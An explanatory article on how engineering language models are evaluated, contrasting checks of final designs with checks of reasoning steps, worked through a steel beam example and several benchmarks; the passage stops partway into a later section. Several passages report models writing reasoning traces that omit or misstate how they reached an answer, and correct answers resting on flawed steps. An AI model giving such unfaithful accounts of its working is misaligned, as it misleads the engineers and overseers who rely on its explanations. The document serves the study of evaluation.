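# Checking results and checking reasoning in engineering language models

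## Four questions to ask of a model's engineering calculation

An engineering language model is a language model, general-purpose or specialised, that someone uses for an engineering analysis, design or operating decision, either alone or with tools such as a circuit simulator. The model itself is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes its output as a probability distribution over a vocabulary. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Repeating this a few hundred times turns a design brief into some paragraphs of working and then a circuit, a beam size or a schedule for a power grid.

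Evaluators can check a model's result or its working, and checking the working takes several separate checks. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of reasoning models across the sciences, reports that most studies in electrical and communications engineering check only the result. A small structural calculation shows what the other checks would add, and a reader can verify every number in it by hand.

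### The beam and its correct solution

A simply supported steel beam, one that rests freely on a support at each end, spans 6 m and carries a uniform load of 10 kN per metre. The stress in the steel may not exceed 150 MPa, and the beam may not sag more than 30 mm, or 1/200 of its span. The problem leaves out the beam's own weight and the factors by which design codes increase loads. The task is to pick the lightest section that meets both limits from the basic IPE series, a standard European family of I-beams.

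The load bends the beam hardest at midspan, where the bending moment is

M = wL²/8 = 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kN·m.

The largest bending stress equals the moment divided by the section modulus W, a number that depends only on the shape of the cross-section. Keeping the stress at or below 150 MPa therefore takes a modulus of at least

W = 45 kN·m / 150 MPa = 300 cm³.

ArcelorMittal's catalogue *Sections and Merchant Bars* (2020) lists a section modulus of 251.9 cm³ for the IPE 220 and 324.3 cm³ for the next size up, the IPE 240. The bending stress would reach about 179 MPa in the IPE 220, which fails the check, and about 139 MPa in the IPE 240.

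The last check is the sag, or midspan deflection, which for this loading is 5wL⁴/(384EI). E is the stiffness of the steel (here 210 GPa, the usual design value) and I is the second moment of area, another property of the cross-section. Stad's *Technical data*, a steel stockist's table, gives 3,892 cm⁴ for the IPE 240, and ArcelorMittal prints 3,891. The deflection comes to about 20.6 mm, which is within the 30 mm limit, so the answer is IPE 240.

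Two details of this solution matter later. First, the word "basic" in the brief excludes the IPE A 270, a thinner-walled variant with the same listed mass of 30.7 kg/m and a larger modulus, 368.3 cm³. Going by Stad's cross-sectional areas (39.12 cm² against 39.15 cm²), the chosen beam is lighter by only about 0.02 kg per metre, and an engineer with 27 mm of headroom to spare might prefer the variant because it is a quarter stiffer. Second, the IPE 220 would have passed the deflection limit, at about 29 mm, so strength alone decides the size of this beam.

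### Right results and valid steps

Suppose a language model receives this brief and replies with some working and "IPE 240". Is the result right? Outcome-based validation means judging a model only by its final answer, design or action. Without reading the working, an evaluator can compare the reply with the known answer or check the named section against the stress and deflection formulas. The second method is sensibly more forgiving, because it would accept the IPE A 270, a safe beam that an answer key would mark wrong.

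The working is the reasoning trace, also known as the chain of thought, which consists of the steps a model writes before or alongside its answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and returns a trace T and an answer A. An evaluator can grade the trace and the answer separately. The same split exists in training, where an outcome reward model gives one score to a whole response and a process reward model scores it step by step.

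Step validity is whether a written step is correct by physics, mathematics and the problem's data, whatever role that step played in reaching the answer. A right result does not guarantee that the steps are valid. Section tables list two moduli side by side, the elastic modulus, which goes with a limit on stress, and a larger plastic modulus, which applies when the whole cross-section yields. A trace might correctly calculate a required modulus of 300 cm³ but then read the plastic column. ArcelorMittal lists plastic moduli of 285.4 cm³ for the IPE 220 and 366.6 cm³ for the IPE 240, so the misreading still leads to the IPE 240, and the answer passes an outcome check. At a lower load of 9 kN/m, the required modulus would be 270 cm³, and the same misreading would select the IPE 220, where the stress would be about 161 MPa, over the limit.

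Some benchmarks score both the answer and the reasoning. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) sets multiple-choice science questions with at least ten options each. It records whether the model picked the correct option, and an LLM judge (a second language model) separately scores the written reasoning against a reference solution. A high reasoning score is decent evidence that the written steps resemble good ones, though how decent depends on the judge. It doesn't show whether those steps had any bearing on the option the model picked.

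### Whether the steps produced the result

That further property is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They were writing about earlier ways of explaining language-processing systems, such as maps of which input words mattered most. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the definition to reasoning traces in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

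Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines will look strange to engineers who check other people's calculations. The first is that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people cannot see the process it is supposed to describe and so end up rating its plausibility. The second is that faithfulness should not be measured against human-provided correct answers either. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well contain the error. So a structural engineer who reads a trace line by line and finds nothing wrong has learned a good deal about its validity, but cannot tell from the reading alone whether it is faithful.

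Even if explanations help users do better work, they may not show how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve.

Validity and faithfulness can come apart in both directions. The cases below are constructed, all on the 10 kN/m beam.

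| What happens | Moment and modulus in the trace | Section named | Steps valid? | Trace faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model derives the size and uses the derivation | 45 kN·m, 300 cm³ | IPE 240 | Yes | Yes |
| The brief mentions that a colleague chose IPE 240; that fixes the answer, and a textbook derivation follows | 45 kN·m, 300 cm³ | IPE 240 | Yes | No |
| The model takes the ends as clamped, uses wL²/12 and sizes the beam from that | 30 kN·m, 200 cm³ | IPE 220 | No | Yes |
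| The model writes the clamped-end moment but names the right beam anyway | 30 kN·m, 200 cm³ | IPE 240 | No | No |

An outcome check rejects only the clamped-end calculation that the model really followed. The trace would be most useful in that case, because it would show an engineer which formula was wrong.

All of these have real counterparts, though the examples here come from arithmetic and word problems. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on the sum 36 + 59. Internally, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, combined something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" with features that do addition. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That method is valid, but the description leaves out a good part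 of what the network did.

Lanham and colleagues give an example of a wrong step that the model followed. In their word problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers had another model plant an error in the trace, changing 24% to 20%. The model under test then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper presents this as picking the closest option. That choice is odd, because 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, but the model did move away from the correct answer. Barez and colleagues use the term "silent error correction" for a wrong step that the model does not follow. In their example, the model gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, to add up the perimeter without mentioning the change.

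Lanham and colleagues point out that a derivation written before the answer did not necessarily lead to it. They call reasoning post-hoc when the model generates it after the conclusion is already fixed, even if the conclusion appears last on the page. They add that post-hoc reasoning is not always unfaithful. For example, a network could in principle calculate the moment and the modulus internally, select IPE 240, and then write down those same steps. The colleague's-choice case is unfaithful because the trace omits the reason for the answer and gives a different one.

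Causal responsibility is narrower and easier to test. A step has it if changing the step changes the answer in the way the step implies. Researchers call such a change an intervention. For example, changing 45 kN·m to 60 kN·m in the trace raises the required modulus to 400 cm³, which calls for an IPE 270 (428.8 cm³). The moment line probably influenced the answer if the model then names the IPE 270, and probably did not if it still names the IPE 240.

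A trace can pass that test and still be unfaithful if it omits something that also influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, the trace must be complete (it must disclose every critical cause), and the reasoning must be sound. The soundness requirement fits awkwardly with the others. Barez and colleagues say it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require correctness, and the clamped-end trace counts as faithful under it.

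The answers to these questions can be matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be strictly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the process it describes. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A design office might find that one model's traces are faithful enough for single-span beams, but it would have to check them again for continuous frames.

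### Whether the result needed every step

A trace is minimal if every step is needed to reach the answer. In the beam example, the deflection check is surplus by this definition, because strength decides the size and the answer is IPE 240 with or without the check. But no engineer would sign the calculation without it, since the brief sets a deflection limit and someone has to show that the beam meets it. If the answer is defined as "IPE 240, within both limits", the check becomes necessary. Whether a trace is minimal therefore depends on what the evaluator counts as the answer.

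### What a trace is made of

The questions about cause arise because the trace is text, while the computation happens in the network's activations, the large arrays of numbers it calculates anew for each token. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so a written "45 kN·m" can affect the choice of section. The network can also reach IPE 240 without using that value, for example by recalling a similar exercise. This is a real possibility here because the beam is a very standard textbook problem.

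Barez and colleagues argue that the mismatch is inherent, because a network of this kind runs many calculations in parallel, often with several routes to the same conclusion, and a single line of prose can describe at most one of them. They concede that part of the evidence comes from small models and may not carry over to larger ones. They also discuss an opposing view that on problems too hard for the network to solve without intermediate steps, the written steps are part of the computation, so the answer has to depend on them. If that is right, the trace for a long multi-stage design may be more faithful than the trace for a single beam, and results on easy exercises will understate how faithful traces are on harder work.

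Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 217 of them base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace is a true account of the model's computation. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the papers from extracts, so the figure is approximate.

Some providers withhold the trace, and others show a summary written by a model. An engineer can check whether the steps in a summary are valid, but the summariser may have left out a step that was in the original reasoning. Nobody outside the provider can edit a hidden trace to see whether the answer changes. The engineer can still check the section the model named with the stress and deflection formulas.

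## How engineering papers check designs and decisions, and why most stop there

Most authors who test an engineering language model would mark a beam size such as "IPE 240" correct without reading the moment calculation behind it. *Reasoning4Sciences* calls validation "largely outcome-based" in systems and communication engineering, which includes electrical, electronic, optical and communication engineering. According to the review, many papers verify the final design or decision, but relatively few directly test whether the intermediate steps are faithful, minimal or causally responsible for the correct answer. The reviewers find this particularly visible in photonic chip design, optical-network automation and power-system assistance. They name CircuChain and EEE-Bench as the clearest attempts to go further. CircuChain separates competence in circuit analysis from compliance with instructions,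 and EEE-Bench exposes failures such as neglecting the diagram that comes with a problem.

This finding is a qualitative judgement on a small body of work. The reviewers don't say how many papers they mean by "many" or "relatively few", and their appendix on the discipline cites only 14 works, three of which are surveys or perspective pieces. They searched the usual literature databases for "reasoning", "language model" and a keyword from the discipline, then kept the papers that use a model's ability to write out its steps. The finding is more informative than the small numbers suggest, because step-by-step reasoning is supposed to help in these papers.

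The appendix on products and processes, which covers mechanical, civil and chemical engineering among other fields, similarly reports that researchers rarely evaluate a reasoning chain. When they do, they mostly read traces by hand or judge them indirectly by validating the final answer, which is still outcome-based validation.

### Simulators and layout rules

*PICBench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives language models 24 design problems for photonic integrated circuits, which are chips that process light instead of electrical current. The model reads a description in ordinary English and returns a netlist, a machine-readable list of components and the connections between them. The netlist passes the syntax check if SAX, an open-source simulator, can produce a frequency response from it without an error. It passes the functional check if that response matches the response of a human expert's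 design for the same problem over wavelengths from 1510 to 1590 nanometres, regardless of how the model arrived at the netlist.

One problem requires a Mach-Zehnder interferometer, a device that splits light between two arms and recombines it. The arms must differ in length by 10 micrometres, and the top arm needs a phase shifter. OpenAI's o1-mini first wired its circuit to a port that did not exist. The benchmark software classified the mistake and sent the model that classification with the simulator's error report, and the next attempt passed.

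Wu and colleagues report results as Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, then

Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They used n = 5. A problem that the model solved once in five attempts therefore adds 0.2 to the sum for Pass@1 and a full 1 to the sum for Pass@5.

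Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, had the best functional Pass@5, solving 15 of the 24 problems (62.5%) with three rounds of error feedback and a prompt that listed common mistakes to avoid. Its syntax score under the same conditions was 100%, so for each of the other nine problems it produced at least one circuit that the simulator could run, but none that worked correctly. Its functional score on a single attempt was 43.33%, and without the feedback or the list of mistakes it was 1.67%.

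The prompt also tells the model to write an analysis of how it generated the netlist, and suggests thinking step by step. SAX never receives that analysis, so a wrong explanation doesn't affect the result of the check. The feedback loop further weakens the link between the analysis and the netlist's correctness. When a netlist runs but fails the functional comparison, the model receives a message that a functional error has occurred and that it should reread the problem. This is a reasonable way to design a circuit, and engineers with a simulator do something similar, but the final netlist may be correct more because of a lucky retry than because of the analysis printed above it.

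A netlist that simulates correctly may still be impossible to manufacture. Chip fabricators publish layout rules, such as the smallest permitted gap between two light channels, and a design-rule check tests the layout against them. A companion check compares the connections in the layout with those in the intended circuit. *PICasso* (2026), a framework that turns a written specification into a photonic layout, runs both checks and a SAX simulation. On the high-complexity circuits in its 36-task benchmark, the structural score reached 92.7% and the functional score 52%. Both are Spec@3 figures, presumably the chance that at least one of three attempts meets the specification. If the structural score reflects the layout checks, as its name suggests, an evaluator who ran only those checks would approve many circuits that do not work.

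*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended simulator checking well beyond photonics. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine domains, including analog chips, control systems, structures, robotics and operating systems. Each task comes with a 100-point rubric, a reference design that proves the task is feasible, and a script that runs the evaluation, often with standard engineering software such as MATLAB or a finite element program. The model does not have to reproduce the reference design. For example, one task is to design a temperature controller for a stirred tank, and infinitely many designs would meet the requirements.

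EngDesign requires each response to have two parts, a reasoning field with the step-by-step working and a configuration with the design choices or code. The script reads the configuration, simulates the design and returns a pass or fail, a score and a log. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of the time over three trials per task, compared with 15.68% for GPT-4o. No model passed any analog-chip task. Guo and colleagues also gave four models their scores and logs and let them retry a subset of 71 tasks, and o3 came close to 60% after ten rounds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these numbers are probably a poor guide to what current models can do, but the checking procedure is less dated.

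One reported metric, "reasoning robustness", has a misleading name. It is the number of tasks a model passed in all three trials divided by the number it passed at least once. The ratio was 0.62 for o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and 0.20 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is useful to know before relying on a model, but it measures the consistency of the designs rather than of the reasoning. A model that passed every time would score 1 even if its three derivations were incompatible.

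Guo and colleagues did look for the causes of failure, labelling the unsuccessful responses of three models by hand. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints together accounted for roughly 55–67% of the failures, and arithmetic slips for at most 9%. Because they labelled only failures, we cannot tell from their results how often a design passed despite faulty working, as in the trace where the model read the wrong column of the section table but still arrived at the IPE 240.

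### Answer keys, operating targets and ratings

Some benchmarks come with the correct answers, so scoring them requires no simulator. *Reasoning4Sciences* describes two of them. In FEABench, a model gets a physical problem and access to finite element software, and must find a specific quantity. In FailureSensorIQ, a model must identify which sensor readings go with which machine faults, and only its final answers are scored. An answer key works well for analysis problems like these, where the physics or the data determine the answer, but poorly for design, as the stirred-tank controller illustrates.

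Operating decisions often come with their own yardstick. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMTE*, adapted a language model to route traffic across wide-area networks, which connect distant data centres. For each pair of sites there are several possible paths, and the system decides what share of the traffic to send down each one. The score is the maximum link utilisation, or MLU:

MLU = the largest value, over all links, of (traffic on the link / capacity of the link).

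Suppose two sites exchange 12 units of traffic over two links, each with a capacity of 10. An even split puts 6 units on each link, for a maximum link utilization (MLU) of 0.6. A 70/30 split puts 8.4 units on one link and raises the MLU to 0.84. A lower MLU is better, and anyone with the traffic data and the routing shares can calculate it.

Yuan and colleagues tested LMTE on five networks, using synthetic traffic for the two largest. On the large and complex networks, its average maximum link utilization (MLU) was 8–15% lower than that of the best competing method. This result is solid, but only outcomes can be checked because LMTE writes no reasoning steps. It feeds encoded traffic and network data into the first eight layers of LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and a small added neural network converts the output directly into routing shares.

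The "reasoning" in the paper's subtitle refers to a theoretical argument. Yuan and colleagues treat routing as a sequence of T small adjustments and prove that a language model whose depth grows only with log T can simulate the sequence with probability at least 1 − 2/T². The model does this by jumping ahead from the first state to the second, the fourth and so on. The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but it does not show that the trained system works this way. If it does, most of the intermediate states never appear anywhere. *Reasoning4Sciences* counts LMTE among the few reasoning models adapted to its field, although the review defines reasoning as generating a step-by-step elaboration. The absence of step checks was therefore not a choice, at least in this paper.

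Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the system to test what they contribute. Removing the language model made the routing worse. Removing the text prompt also made it worse, raising the MLU by 8–15%. They take the prompt result as evidence that the design is interpretable. It is good evidence that the prompt influences the routing, but an operator can't learn from it why a particular path received 40% of the traffic.

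When the output is mostly text, evaluators tend to resort to ratings. In *GAIA*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2 for power dispatch, which means deciding how much each generator should produce. They generated much of the training data by simulation. To create examples of safe and unsafe operations, for instance, they disconnected a heavily loaded line in a model grid and recalculated the power flow. They labelled the operation safe if the calculation converged.

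They could in principle have put GAIA's own recommendations through the same calculation. They used ElecBench instead, a benchmark of true-or-false, multiple-choice and open questions, with GPT-4 as the scorer. Its scores for power dispatch, apparently out of 10, include the following:

| Model | Factuality | Logicality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.419 | 9.036 | 9.292 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.289 | 7.487 | 9.194 |
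| GAIA-70b | 5.859 | 8.231 | 9.750 |
| LLaMA2-70b | 5.556 | 7.053 | 9.625 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 4.575 | 6.890 | 9.736 |

Fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's factuality by 0.3 points and its logicality by almost 1.2, so the grader, GPT-4, rated the answers as more logical but not much more accurate. The smallest model has the worst factuality in the table but very nearly the best safety score. GPT-4 is therefore very unlikely to have based the safety scores on whether the grid would stay within its limits, and more likely to have based them on cautious wording.

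GPT-4 also graded its own answers in this comparison, and it had helped write GAIA's training questions, so Cheng and colleagues seem too generous in calling it an impartial scorer. The logicality score comes closest to checking reasoning, but it measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

*When Large Language Models Meet Optical Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a more elaborate rating. Its assistant connects GPT-4 to a library of documents and calculation tools for running fibre-optic networks. Three of the assistant's six tasks were compressing batches of network alarms, ranking them by urgency and suggesting remedies. The other three were estimating signal quality, analysing the state of the network and improving its performance. The team ran 80 scenarios per task in each of five configurations, from plain GPT-4 to GPT-4 with both a detailed prompt and the library,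 for 2,400 tests in all.

Some of these tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers scored each response by the proportion of key elements it contained. These included valid information, complete steps, accurate intermediate results, consistent format and expert judgement. Plain GPT-4 came last on every task, and the version with both additions came first.

The evaluation of this assistant is a partial exception to the practice of checking only outcomes, because accurate intermediate results earn credit. But the rubric combines that credit with format and the experts' opinion in a single accuracy figure, so readers can't tell from the total whether a response lost marks for a wrong signal-quality value or an untidy layout.

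The study's other metric was semantic similarity. A separate language model turned each response and the expected output into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the researchers measured how close the two lists were. This is a risky way to check an engineering instruction, because "use an IPE 220" and "use an IPE 240" would be rated as nearly the same even if only the IPE 240 were safe for the beam.

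### Why authors stop at the result

Authors rarely explain why they left the steps unscored. The literature documents several practical obstacles, but readers mostly have to infer how much each one affected a particular study.

Existing tools such as SAX, MATLAB and finite element programs can test a design without supervision, in the format engineers already use. *Reasoning4Sciences* observes that the most successful systems in electrical and communications engineering rarely rely on free-form answers alone. They produce structured files that other software can check. Examples include the photonic design system PhIDO, the schematic generator CircuitLM and, for communication problems, DeepForm. No comparable program can check a prose explanation of why a circuit should work. Convenience probably drives the choice of check, although this is an inference.

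Another reason Guo and colleagues give for preferring simulation is that they want to judge solutions on "engineering merit rather than textual plausibility". This is a good argument against grading a design by how convincing its description sounds, and the GAIA safety scores somewhat support it. It is a weaker argument against checking the steps themselves, because a wrong formula in the working is also an engineering fault, and a checker can find it without rewarding good prose.

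The scarcity of reference material is better documented. To score steps automatically, an evaluator needs something to compare them with, ideally a gold trace, which is a derivation whose intermediate quantities are all known to be correct. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that systems and communication engineering lacks human-validated reasoning traces and rubrics for scoring the process. In products and processes engineering, the datasets that people have fully verified are typically small. The larger ones were usually generated by language models, and the reviewers warn that they may contain mistakes. One attempt to get around the shortage is EngTrace, which generates engineering problems and their steps from program templates.

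A correct solution may take a different route from the gold trace. Guo and colleagues document this for designs, and the point extends easily to derivations. In the beam example, a model could try the standard sections in order of size instead of calculating the required modulus of 300 cm³. It would reject the IPE 220 on stress, accept the IPE 240, check the deflection and stop. Every step is valid, but a checker that looked for the modulus would mark the trace down for following ordinary engineering practice.

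A human expert could recognise both routes, but experts are expensive. This is best documented outside engineering, in the astronomy appendix of *Reasoning4Sciences*, which notes that specialists validated models' reasoning steps by hand in a few studies and judges that doing so for a large set of problems would be very costly and time-consuming. A rough calculation for EngDesign shows the scale. Twelve models attempted the tasks three times each, though two attempted only the text-only tasks, which comes to about 3,500 responses. At ten minutes per response, reading the working would take close to 600 hours, and an analog chip design would probably take longer than ten minutes. Once written, the evaluation scripts can grade the same responses without an expert.

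Tools and multiple agents also make it harder to decide whose reasoning to check. *Reasoning4Sciences* points out that once a system includes retrieval, agents and simulators, a benchmark compares whole systems and no longer isolates the reasoning model. When Wang and colleagues' assistant estimates signal quality, GPT-4 translates the request into instructions and a standard physical model of noise in optical fibre does the calculation. A correct value in the response is therefore mainly evidence about the noise model, and shows little about GPT-4 except that it called the right tool with the right inputs. *Large language models for optical network O&M* (2026) proposes splitting such work among several agents, each with its own duties, which would add hand-offs to trace.

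The attribution problem is documented, but whether it discourages step checking is less clear. Tool use can even make checking easier, because a logged instruction to a simulator is more precise than a prose description of that instruction. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend recording the operations and outputs at each stage so operators can find the root cause of a fault. They also want a person to review any instruction before it reaches the network.

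The use of closed models is the weakest of the usual explanations for why papers check only results. The reviewers report that studies of products and processes mainly used proprietary models, and some providers hide or summarise their models' traces. But the claim that this is why authors check only results is an inference, and it fits two of the benchmarks here poorly. Wu and colleagues told their models to write an analysis before each netlist, and Guo and colleagues asked for a reasoning field alongside each design. An engineer could have checked the steps in either, but the evaluation software scored only the netlist or the design.

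## When a correct result is enough evidence

Whether it is enough to score only a netlist or a design depends on what readers want to conclude. A simulation can settle whether one circuit works. The conclusion that the model can design circuits also covers designs that nobody has simulated yet, and anyone who copies the model's analysis into a report is relying on text that the simulation did not check.

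### The case for checking only the result

Suppose an engineer needs one beam to carry 10 kN/m over 6 m, and a model proposes an IPE 240. The engineer calculates the stress and deflection and finds both within their limits. These results don't depend on whether the model derived the size, remembered it from a textbook or picked it at random, and a mistake discovered later in the model's working would not change them. The engineer's calculation already justifies the beam, so the model's reasoning trace is not needed as evidence.

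Engineers accepted results without a derivation long before language models existed. Evolutionary optimisation programs, for example, vary a shape at random and keep the versions that score best in a simulation. They produce no derivation, and engineers judge the shapes by their simulated performance.

A correct result can be enough evidence even when the model is unreliable. If the check includes everything that matters, the accepted designs are as reliable as the check, and a poor model just needs more attempts. Requiring valid steps as well would reject good designs, such as an IPE 240 that a model names after writing down the wrong moment. Experts would also spend time checking text that nobody needs.

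This argument is correct for a single checked design. But it assumes that the check covers every requirement and that people use only the checked design, without trusting the model's next design unchecked or relying on its explanation.

### Requirements that the check leaves out

The engineer above has missed a requirement. The brief asked for the lightest section, but a heavier IPE 300 would have passed the same stress and deflection checks. The engineer also needs to show that the next size down, the IPE 220, is too weak. That one extra calculation is enough because the modulus rises with each size in the basic series.

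Other omissions are harder to notice. A slender beam can buckle sideways at a stress well below the limit unless a floor or bracing holds its top flange in place. The brief doesn't mention this, and neither formula covers it. If the model's trace includes the line "assume the floor slab restrains the top flange", a reader learns about a condition that the outcome check left out. An engineer who doesn't care where the answer came from therefore still has reason to read the trace, although adding buckling to the check is the better remedy.

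### New cases that nobody checks

Outcome tests can support a claim about future designs too, provided that those designs resemble the test problems. Suppose a model solves all n problems in a random sample of the work it will do. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A perfect score on 300 beam problems puts the failure rate below about 1%, without anyone having to read the derivations. PICBench has only 24 problems, so a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of about 12%. Engineering benchmarks tend to be small, and real jobs may differ in ways the test problems don't cover.

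A wrong formula can easily survive a small test. Suppose a model calculates the midspan moment as wL²/9 instead of wL²/8. For the 6 m beam it gets

M = 10 × 6²/9 = 40 kN·m and W = 40 kN·m / 150 MPa = 267 cm³.

The required section modulus lies between those of the IPE 220 (252 cm³) and the IPE 240 (324 cm³), so the model correctly picks the IPE 240. Any moment between 37.8 and 48.6 kN·m leads to the same section, so the model could divide wL² by anything from about 7.4 to 9.5 and still pass.

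With a longer span of 6.5 m, the correct moment is 52.8 kN·m, which requires 352 cm³ and an IPE 270. The wrong formula gives 46.9 kN·m and 313 cm³, so the model picks the IPE 240 again, and the real stress would be about 163 MPa. A deflection check would not catch this, because an IPE 240 of this length sags about 28.4 mm, which is within both the original 30 mm limit and 1/200 of the longer span (32.5 mm). A stress check on the chosen section would catch it, but only if someone still runs one after the success at 6 m.

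The table applies both formulas to a range of spans, using the moduli in British Steel's *European IPE sections datasheet* (2026). The load is unchanged and the deflection limit is 1/200 of each span. The strength requirement determines the section size in every row.

| Span | Modulus from wL²/8 | Correct section | Modulus from wL²/9 | Section the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 133 cm³ | IPE 180 | 119 cm³ | IPE 180 |
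| 5 m | 208 cm³ | IPE 220 | 185 cm³ | IPE 200 (too weak) |
| 6 m | 300 cm³ | IPE 240 | 267 cm³ | IPE 240 |
| 6.5 m | 352 cm³ | IPE 270 | 313 cm³ | IPE 240 (too weak) |
| 7 m | 408 cm³ | IPE 270 | 363 cm³ | IPE 270 |
| 8 m | 533 cm³ | IPE 300 | 474 cm³ | IPE 300 |

This model would score 80% on a test of the five whole-metre spans, and its developers might well attribute the one failure to careless arithmetic. Comparing its moments with the correct values would show that they are 11% too low in every row.

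An outcome check misses the error at 6 m only because the basic series has large gaps between sizes. Stad also lists a thinner-walled variant, the IPE A 240, with a modulus of 277.7 cm³ and a mass of 26.1 kg/m. If the brief allowed such variants, the model would choose this one for the 6 m beam, the stress would be about 162 MPa, and an outcome check would reveal the wrong formula on the first try. An evaluator can get a similar benefit more easily by asking for the required modulus along with the section, because a wrong derivation is much less likely to produce 300 cm³ than to lead to the correct choice among a few standard sizes.

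Running the model again does not help. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that extra sampling may reduce random variation while a shared systematic error stays the same. Ten runs that used wL²/9 at 6.5 m would all return an IPE 240, so a majority vote would not catch the mistake. Even the same problem in different words may count as a new case, because Xiao and Zhu note that reasoning models sometimes solve a difficult problem and then fail when someone rephrases it slightly or adds irrelevant details.

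### People who rely on the explanation

Sometimes the working matters because someone will reuse it. Suppose the 40 kN·m moment goes into the building's records, and years later the owner wants to raise the load on the 6 m beam to 12 kN/m. An engineer scales the recorded moment up by a fifth to 48 kN·m, sees that an IPE 240 can take 48.6 kN·m, and approves the change. The true moment is 54 kN·m, which exceeds that limit and produces a stress of about 167 MPa. The outcome check was right about the beam under its original load, but it did not cover the moment that the engineer reused.

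This engineer needed valid steps, whether or not the model had used them to reach its answer. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to learn about the model, for instance why it named the wrong section at 6.5 m or what it will do at 9 m. If the model recalled the section from memory and then wrote out a textbook derivation, the engineer could safely reuse the derivation but could not use it to predict the model's next mistake.

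### How often correct answers rest on flawed steps

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a correct answer comes with flawed working. Several studies have measured that rate in mathematics and programming. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions by twelve openly available models to problems from four mathematics collections. They asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the earliest wrong step, if any, in each solution. Three annotators had to agree, and the team brought in up to two more when the first three did not.

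Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% (7 of 200) for the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 18.8% (94 of 500) for the harder problems in MATH. For olympiad-level problems, they found one in 32.2% (161 of 500) for OlympiadBench and 51.8% (259 of 500) for Omni-MATH. The rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the others.

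These percentages describe versions of Qwen and Llama from 2024 or earlier, and are not estimates for today's models or for engineering. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the annotators could not agree, and these may have come from the hardest problems. The annotators also counted a missing justification as an error, which is serious in a proof but usually matters less than a wrong coefficient in a beam calculation. The trend with difficulty seems more likely to carry over than the individual percentages.

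Later work suggests that the problem persists, at least in small models. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its extended reasoning mode switched off. In responses with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. This is a share of steps, so it is not comparable with the 18.8% for MATH, which is a share of whole solutions. In responses with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct, so an outcome check is also a poor measure of what a failed attempt got right.

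An experiment on computer code comes closer to engineering, because an evaluator can look up a running program's intermediate values exactly. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) tested CodeReasoner-7B, a model whose training had rewarded only final results. The model predicted 85.6% of final outputs correctly but only 63.5% of intermediate values. Assuming that each case has a similar number of intermediate values, about a quarter of the values in cases with correct outputs must have been wrong, even if every value in the other cases was wrong too.

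Responses that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning can also get into training data. Developers often train a model on pairs of its own responses, with one marked as better. *PRO-Step* (2026), which deals with answering questions from retrieved documents, reports that when the better response was chosen only by its final answer, 19.8% of the preferred responses reached a correct answer through at least one flawed step. Scoring the steps as well reduced this to 10.7%. Another language model labelled the flaws, so both figures depend on its judgement.

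### A model with mostly valid steps

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, an audit by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), suggests the opposite. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on logic puzzles. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer in the required format and 0 for anything else, so the training never directly rewarded a valid reasoning step.

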